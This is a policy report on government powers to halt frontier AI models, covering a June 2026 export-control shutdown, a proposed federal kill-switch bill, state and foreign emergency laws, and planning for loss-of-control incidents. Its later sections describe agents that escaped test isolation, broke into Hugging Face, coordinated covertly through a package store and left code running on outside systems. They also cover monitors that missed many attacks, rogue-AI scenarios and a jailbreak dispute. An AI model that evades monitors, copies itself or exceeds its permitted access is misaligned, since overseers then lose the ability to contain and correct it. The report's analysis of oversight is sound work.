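Suppose a government restricts a closed model because it is unusually good at hacking. On these figures, anyone could download a comparable model five to seven months after the closed one appeared. If officials took three months to decide, about as long as the European Commission took to ask for a full count of the summer's incidents, the restriction would be useful for only two to four months. On Raschka's general figure, the restriction would begin at about the time the open-weight equivalent was released.

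A few months can still be valuable if software companies use them to find and fix the flaws the model can exploit, but they are of little use to a government that hopes to keep the ability from criminals permanently.

Restricting a model before its release leaves more time before open-weight models catch up. If a developer today kept a model in-house for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, it would be about nine months ahead of open-weight models at the start of that period. Limiting access might also slow the catching up, since US investigators have found that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities.

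Stopping Chinese developers from releasing open-weight models would probably achieve less than people in the Washington debate imply. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, open-weight models would go from about three months behind that frontier to about six, and the Chinese models already downloaded would still work.

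## Ordering a shutdown in an emergency

A restriction that is useful for only a few months has to take effect quickly. Emergency orders are meant for such cases, because investigations, fines and new laws are slow. A government first forced a frontier model offline worldwide in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used an export law. Most other such powers are either proposals or general laws that no government has used on a frontier model.

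| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Who must obey | Review | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | A risk to national security from an export | Commerce Department | The company that receives the letter | Courts, on narrow grounds | Foreign users of a US company |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | A "covered incident" has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Companies with large revenue from very large models | Petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court | No separate rule for foreign companies |
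| California's proposal | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control | State officials | Large developers | Courts, while the order stays in force | Weak against copies on outside servers |
| EU AI Act | Whenever "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | EU Court of Justice | The EU market |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | A threat of serious damage to people, the environment or security | Ministers | Anyone in the UK | Parliament within seven days, and the courts | None |

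### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Two days later, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent he was worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

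Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any "foreign person" access, even inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

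The letter did not order a shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the requirement applied immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

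The letter had no end date. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls. In his explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited only a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 19 days offline.

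### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's side on X on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that senior officials described the controls as a last resort. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes Sacks as saying that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

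Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company says the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government, and it told Axios that officials had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

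Later tests supported Anthropic on the main technical point. The company reviewed the Amazon report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and much older Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If that is right, people could still get everything in the report from other models after Fable 5 was taken offline.

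The tests have limits, since Anthropic ran them itself and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. A more persistent attacker might have got more. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic had said publicly that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. It argued that Fable's safeguards made serious ones take a lot of effort, and that monitoring would catch attackers who got through.

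The government offered nothing as detailed in public. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of his department, was responsible for such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was real but did not justify a worldwide shutdown.

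The order gave the government leverage. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and a share of its computing power for joint research. It is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If such a scale had been published before June, both sides could have based their arguments on it.

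### Political abuse and disruption

Anthropic already had a poor relationship with the administration. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, and Jassy's warning plausibly explains the timing.

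Whatever the motive for the letter, the procedure did little to prevent one from being sent for bad reasons. One department could send it privately, with no published standard to meet and without any other department's agreement. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, do not have to approve such letters. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access.

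The order also put pressure on other companies. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next laboratory to submit a model for voluntary testing, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". The testing is less voluntary if a company that declines can expect a letter like the one Anthropic received.

Much of the harm fell on people who had done nothing wrong. Axios reports that the loss of the models weakened allied countries' cyber defences. Mythos 5's approved users were looking for flaws that attackers might later exploit, and even those on the 26 June list lost two weeks. If open-weight models trail closed ones by five to seven months in hacking ability, those two weeks were 7–9% of the defenders' head start.

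The longer a shutdown lasts, the more likely the threat must be to justify it. Suppose, using invented figures, that switching off a model costs its users $50 million a day and prevents an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. A three-day halt costs $150 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 1.5%. A 19-day halt costs $950 million, so the chance must be above 9.5%. Officials can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence if they have to review the order within days.

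### Whether using a model is an export

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS regularly uses such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

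The legal provisions Lutnick cited fit the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of them concerns exports that help military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter also restricted users in Britain and Japan, and it did not identify any military use. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed that provision's interagency and public-notice process. Kessler answered that "is informed" letters need no such review. That is how BIS normally handles the letters, but the emerging-technology law may still require it.

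A more basic question is whether Anthropic exported anything when someone in Paris typed a question into Fable 5. The model's weights stayed on the company's servers, and the user received only an answer. For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. An engineer who shows secret chip designs to a foreign colleague in Texas makes a deemed export, but it is much less clear that a company makes one by letting that colleague use a chatbot.

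BIS's earlier rules favour Anthropic here. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

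The government has two reasonable replies. The first is that access may gradually transfer the technology, because a foreign laboratory can question a model millions of times and train its own model on the answers. But Harvard Law Review notes that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. The second is that some answers may be controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack. That reading would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers.

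A control on the weights alone would have had a much firmer legal basis. It would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but it would have barred some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the model. Rozenshtein observes that they might have included the people who could fix the problem.

Courts may never decide these questions. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Fable's answers are informational material that the government may not restrict. The government withdrew the order a week later. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

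Even if remote use is an export, the power to control exports is a poor tool for an AI emergency. It worked as a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. A company that checked passports could have kept serving millions of Americans. If an AI agent with an American operator were attacking hospitals in Ohio from a data centre in Virginia, there might be no export to control.

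### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, used the June episode to argue for a power designed for such emergencies. In *AI already too powerful*, he objects that the government had to improvise, with no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a global shutdown. On 23 July he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, could order any of these steps. Companies would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days.

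The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between the EU's threshold and California's. The bill refers to the "prevailing" price without fixing a date. If computing prices halved, the threshold would double to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law might no longer cover an unchanged model near the line.

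The bill covers a company only if it also makes the system available to others through a hosted service or something similar, and if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. This revenue test is narrower than California's, which counts revenue from everything a company sells.

| Company | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that uses a powerful model only in-house | No | It does not offer the model to anyone else |
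| A laboratory whose model earned $400 million last year | No | Too little revenue |
| A large developer that released its model three days ago | Disputed | The model itself earned nothing last year |
| A developer that only publishes weights | Probably not | A download is not clearly a hosted service |
| A small firm that removes a downloaded model's safeguards | No | Too little revenue |
| A software company that earned $600 million from a product built on someone else's model | Yes | The bill includes systems that incorporate a covered model |

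A newly released model, as Fable 5 was, is the most awkward case. Read literally, the bill would not have applied to Fable 5 until January 2027 at the earliest. A regulator could argue that "technology" means Claude as a continuing product, so revenue from earlier versions counts. Homeland Security could settle the point, because the bill would require it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department could also cover smaller companies, though it would have to consider the burden on small businesses.

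A covered incident can take four forms: a model or a person interferes with a lawful order to shut the model down; the model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage; the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system; or the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls the last a loss-of-control scenario, and it counts even if it causes no death or damage. That makes the trigger much easier to meet than California's current definition of a critical safety incident.

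But Homeland Security can issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. In June nobody had shown that Fable 5 had harmed anyone or escaped control, and the worry was that people might misuse it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to that episode, but the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. It mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only when describing the technical controls that companies may have to build.

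The bill handles disruption better than export law does. Before requiring specific controls, officials must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies could slow a model, disable one ability or switch customers to an earlier version. An order must be proportionate, and the company must warn users the order may affect. Disabling the disputed ability might have avoided most of the disruption in June, and the dispute ended in roughly that way.

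A company could petition Homeland Security within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order, so an unjustified shutdown could last for months if judges did not suspend it.

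Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher penalty would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with just enough revenue to be covered (about $1.4 million a day), and about 15% of the daily revenue of a company with $50 billion a year. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing either penalty, but the attorney general could go to court at once to stop a violation.

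### Whether the bill covers a test that goes wrong

Lieu's office also presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. But the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the attack occurred during an internal evaluation, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so the bill might not cover it.

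The argument for excluding it is that the models were undergoing a structured test of their hacking ability throughout. The phrase "other structured testing" is undefined and does not require the test to stay inside a laboratory. Congress might also have good reason to protect such tests, since developers would run fewer if each bad result could bring a federal order.

The opposing argument rests on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which must take place in a controlled environment and simulate real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were real, and OpenAI did not control them. On this reading, the attack took place outside the test in which the incident began. The undefined phrase should then have a similar meaning, because it comes right after "red-teaming" and implies that red-teaming is one kind of structured testing.

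The second reading is better. An exclusion for tests makes sense because simulated harm hurts nobody, but that reason no longer applies once an agent breaks into a real company. The drafters had no chance to address this problem when they wrote this wording, since the copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI came forward. The sponsors kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill on 23 July. A clause limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays within the test environment would remove the doubt.

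Even without the exclusion, the bill would still define covered companies by the technology they make available to others. OpenAI had never offered customers the research model that did most of the damage, so Homeland Security might have to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, much as the European Commission might. Even then, an order would have had little left to stop, because OpenAI had begun halting the tests before it told the public about them.

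### The bill's prospects

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that members could still pass it in time. In October the Republican Brett Guthrie also supported requiring developers to keep a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

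Its chances may be better in the next Congress. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Moran will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. Separately, Leadership Now Project, a business group, has called for the government to have authority to halt deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks.

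The main disagreement is over who should control the switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies to control it and not any government. The events of summer 2026 give him some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic both began stopping their tests without an order on the day they understood or suspected a problem. A government power matters when a company refuses, and the one alleged refusal so far came in June, over a risk that looks minor in hindsight. But a company with billions in daily sales at stake might be less willing to stop next time, which is a reason for governments to have the power but use it only when a company refuses.

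### California and other states

California's proposed power would work roughly that way. In September, Governor Newsom ordered a group of experts to study an emergency shutoff, though CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not require one. The resulting recommendations came out in November. They would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that officials could also act if a company was unable to contain the system.

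Unlike the federal bill, California's proposal would let officials act before any harm occurred. They would have to show "compelling" evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people could well lose control of the system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and cancel the order once the danger passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but would have to obey it until the court did. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every shutdown.

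These conditions address several of the complaints about the June letter, though words such as "compelling" leave officials considerable discretion. The proposal also covers internal use more directly than the federal bill. Companies would prepare plans with their cloud providers to stop training runs and disable agents, and independent testers would check those plans regularly. The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk.

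None of this is law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations that the legislature would have to pass, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them. Newsom signed two AI bills in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent safety assessment and a register of AI auditors, but neither provides a shutdown power. In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek ordered work in September on purchasing rules, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems, but rules for the state's own purchases would not let Oregon halt a private company's model.

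### The EU and other countries

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses risks the Act's usual fine for general-purpose models, which could reach €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in turnover. The US federal government and California are still debating such a power.

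But the procedure suits a defective product better than a runaway agent. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and it must hear the developer before imposing a fine. The Act sets no emergency timetable for these requests. Withdrawing a model from the market would also have little effect on a research model that was never on it, so the dispute about whether the Act covers testing matters here too. For AI systems, as opposed to models, national authorities can generally require a withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days, but an agent can do a great deal in that time.

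To order a shutdown, the United Kingdom would probably have to use its general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The act lets ministers make temporary regulations with the force of an act of Parliament if an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even if they do. These limits are a strong safeguard against abuse. The threshold for using the powers is high, and the government did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be unlikely to qualify.

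Australia has a power better suited to computer systems, although it was written to protect critical infrastructure, not to control AI. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the government can direct an operator, including some data-centre companies, to act during a serious incident. If the operator cannot or will not comply, the government's own specialists can intervene in its systems, provided the prime minister and the defence minister agree. This could help against an AI agent running in an Australian data centre if the centre's owner did not know how to stop it.

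China's general plan for national emergencies, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks, but it does not set out a procedure for stopping a particular model. Chinese authorities have other ways to do that. With the State Council's approval, the Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in a region during a major security emergency. Chinese authorities can probably act faster than their Western counterparts, but companies have much less chance of an independent review.

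These powers are strongest against domestic companies. The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic is American and had staff, customers and servers that the US government could reach. To enforce a similar order against a developer in Hangzhou, the government would have had to rely on cloud hosts and other intermediaries. British ministers could give orders to Google DeepMind's staff in London, but not to a data centre in Oklahoma. A national shutdown power is therefore not a complete answer, but this is a weak argument against having one, since most frontier developers are in the United States.

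### What a halt depends on

A legal order to stop a model works only if someone can carry it out. The company must know everywhere the model is running, stop it from producing output, revoke its agents' passwords and permissions, and prevent other software from restarting them automatically. It should do this without deleting records that investigators need, so the federal bill requires companies to preserve the weights and logs. If the model also runs on other companies' servers, those companies have to act too. For example, Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the model would have to be stopped on all three.

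OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. By comparison, about four and a half hours passed between the June letter's arrival and the loss of Fable 5, although Anthropic spent part of that time talking to officials. Stopping one job is also simpler than withdrawing a service from the public.

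If 700 agents each made one request a second, they would still make 24,500 requests in the 35 seconds before they stopped. OpenAI has reduced this risk by running its frontier training without live internet access. A halt also doesn't undo what agents have already done. In one of Anthropic's incidents, code that Claude had put online ran on 15 outside systems, and stopping Claude would not by itself have removed that code.

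The 35 seconds are counted from the moment somebody gives the order. In OpenAI's incident, the security alert came 54 days late, so cutting the halt time from an hour to 35 seconds would have made almost no difference. An alert on the first day could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Bill Gates similarly told Politico that a kill switch is "not enough" and that the industry should concentrate on continuous automated monitoring.

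One argument for the federal bill adds to the worry about false assurance. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argues in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can shut down their agents will release them faster and use them where more is at stake. That is a benefit if the switch works, but if it fails, people will have taken greater risks because they trusted it. A company therefore needs to test its switch on a running system, without warning the staff who operate it, and measure how long it takes both to detect a problem and to stop it.

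Outside testers would help, but Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work. California's experts suggest that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them. The auditors would also have to check whether a model could resist being shut down or copy itself to another server before the shutdown. According to Al Bayan, the California report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

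## Responding across borders when no operator can stop the system

If a criminal releases a self-copying agent and disappears, or the copies run on hacked machines in several countries, there may be nobody who can carry out a shutdown order. Officials then have to stop the system themselves, with help from other governments they can't command. They have to detect the system, share what they know, classify the case, escalate it to people with enough authority, contain the system, restore services and learn from what happened.

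AI laws so far deal mainly with reporting. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, notes that California, New York and the EU impose reporting duties, "but reporting is not response". The United States has no federal plan for what to do once a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), describes gaps in detection, escalation and containment. Governments have no agreed list of warning signs, and they depend on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders rarely check. Companies' safety frameworks don't set a clear threshold for when an incident becomes an emergency. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain an AI that has already gained control of significant resources.

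Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain their models. They also want governments to agree on what counts as loss of control, track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory reporting. They call for developers, national AI institutes and government departments to coordinate internationally. OpenAI's late alert in July 2026 showed that the concern about detection was justified. But the recommendations on containment rely heavily on developers, who can do little about an open-weight model on someone else's machines.

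### Detecting the system and sharing what is known

Under OpenAI's new alarm procedure, an AI monitor reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 specially designed attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten trials and never caught 20 others.

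When copies run on hacked machines, which such monitors can't reach, the victims will probably notice first. Counting the agents can also be difficult. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) examines the two groups of OpenAI agents that got out of hand in 2026. The agents on a dormant German programming wiki made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names they had chosen themselves. Nobody could tell from the names how many agents there were.

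The Hugging Face attack also shows why closing one channel may not be enough. OpenAI meant to keep the agents behind it apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent took over the founder's work and directed hundreds of others. Simon compares this to people in a disaster, who use whatever means of communication still works. The comparison is useful for planning, though the investigators warned that their automated analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated. Some agents refused to join, and some challenged the others.

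Governments already have several ways to share warnings. Many countries have a computer emergency response team, which exchanges information about attacks with teams abroad. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, helps countries set up these teams. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, proposes extending that work to AI incidents. Police forces have a separate network under the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, whose contacts can ask each other at any hour to preserve data.

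National AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The network has mainly worked on testing models together. Its members could help a cyber-response team understand what an agent can do, but the network cannot order anyone to disconnect a server. Cyber-response teams are the best channel in the first hours of an incident, because an attack by an AI agent initially looks like any other.

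### Deciding when to escalate

Somebody then has to decide whether the case needs ministers and foreign governments or only a technical warning. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for this decision. An official first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it falls in an excluded area, such as military use. The official escalates the case immediately, even if nobody has been harmed, if a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone takes a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model. Otherwise, the official groups incidents with a common cause, rates the harm, and considers whether the harm crosses borders, whether it is reversible and whether the incident was a near miss.

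Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no international response. The criteria worked well for a single severe event, such as an AI-assisted espionage campaign. But a case they classed as loss of control, involving a misaligned autonomous agent, warranted only an alert. Officials would therefore need a precise definition of loss of control before using it as an automatic trigger. No government had to act on the results, so the test shows only how the criteria sort incidents.

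Existing laws mostly take effect only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They propose escalating earlier when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. A self-copying agent on hacked machines would usually meet the conditions on time and visibility, but whether severe harm is likely depends on what the agent can do.

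Another weakness is that these laws assess incidents one at a time. An agent that did $20,000 of damage at each of 500 companies would do $10 million in total, but no single company's report would look alarming. The EU requires banks and other financial firms to add up technology incidents with the same cause. Its rules for these firms also use moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or disruption in two member states, which a firm can check quickly.

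### When regaining control is extremely costly or impossible

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on what happens after an AI is outside human control. It starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Governments need plans to contain the AI, remove it and recover in the first case, but no response plan will help in the second, so they have to act beforehand to prevent it.

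Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases into accidents and adversarial cases. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, or people become too dependent on them to switch them off. The appropriate response is a circuit breaker, which acts automatically and resets easily, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control, and officials should respond with deliberate steps that they keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Responses fall into three classes, depending on how much infrastructure is affected.

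| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Response to an accident | Response to an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic off switches, isolation, human approval of actions | Closer monitoring, isolation, use of other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of parts of the national network | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
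| 2 | Widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

One of Gruetzemacher's Class 0 examples closely resembles what happened at Hugging Face two months later. In the example, a rogue agent in a data centre spreads malware, the developer detects and stops it, and later tests take place in a more secure environment. An incident can therefore cause serious damage without justifying any restrictions on a country's infrastructure.

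The distinction between accidents and adversaries is useful but hard to apply during an incident. If officials treat an adversarial AI as an accident, they may restore the network while hidden copies remain. A criminal's self-copying agent also fits neither category neatly, since it may resist removal only because someone told it to. Treating it as adversarial would be safer, because the main concern at that point is whether it will come back. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to tell the cases apart.

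Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the measures would cause. That rule is sensible within one country but incomplete across borders, which the framework does not cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that disconnecting a country's network would cost it $300 million and prevent $50 million of damage there and $1 billion elsewhere. Disconnecting would be worthwhile for the world as a whole, but the country would lose a net $250 million unless others compensated it.

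For systems that would otherwise be impossible to stop, Gruetzemacher recommends building in physical limits that even a very capable AI could not get round. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from equipment under human control, and people could keep the ability to shut down power stations by hand. Governments should also prepare supplies of food, medicine and electricity so that a drastic shutdown would do less harm and leaders would be more willing to order one.

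Gruetzemacher regards these investments as easier to agree on than a pause in AI development. That seems plausible, because stockpiles and manual switches are also useful in other disasters. But no list of the necessary protections exists yet, and many of them would do little unless most countries adopted them. The further claim that strong defences would deter an AI from seeking control is more speculative, because it assumes the AI would judge its chances accurately and give up if they were poor.

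### Drastic global options

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. Vermeer assesses only measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

| Option | What it would disrupt | Why Vermeer doubts it |
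|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Power, telecommunications and electronics over large areas | Unpredictable effect on shielded equipment, possible nuclear retaliation, and perhaps more harm to people than to the AI |
| A global internet shutdown | Finance, public safety, industrial control and most long-distance communication | Too many alternative routes and foreign companies, and the AI would survive on the machines it already occupied |
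| Software that spreads and uses up computing power | The computers it reached, including innocent people's | The AI might defeat it, and people might be unable to remove it afterwards |
| An AI that hunts and deletes the rogue AI | Potentially much less than the other options | It might need so much independence that people lost control of it too |

An internet shutdown would also cut responders off from their main way to coordinate. They would have to find the AI on machines in many countries and remove it, without email and without online access to those machines. A capable AI might keep communicating by routes that people rarely use.

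None of the options is reliable. Vermeer considers the AI tools somewhat more promising than the others, but nobody has shown that they would work. Vermeer therefore recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on responses with other countries in advance. With prior agreement, each country could cut power to particular data centres or isolate parts of its own network, which would do far less damage than a global measure.

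Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, is slightly more optimistic than Vermeer about disrupting networks, because disrupting even part of the internet may slow an AI enough to be useful. Gruetzemacher would also use the AI tools mainly after containment, to remove what is left. Both agree that a government acting alone would be in a poor position. Neither paper gives officials a good reason to consider the global options for anything like the incidents of 2026.

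### Restoring services and learning from the incident

After containing an AI, officials will face pressure to reconnect hospitals, banks and businesses. Gruetzemacher warns that reconnecting them before removing the threat may undo the containment, because an adversarial AI could have left inactive copies on ordinary devices that might start again once the restrictions end. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" and keeping them there until checks are complete. Countries also need to coordinate the timing, since one that reconnects too early could reinfect its neighbours.

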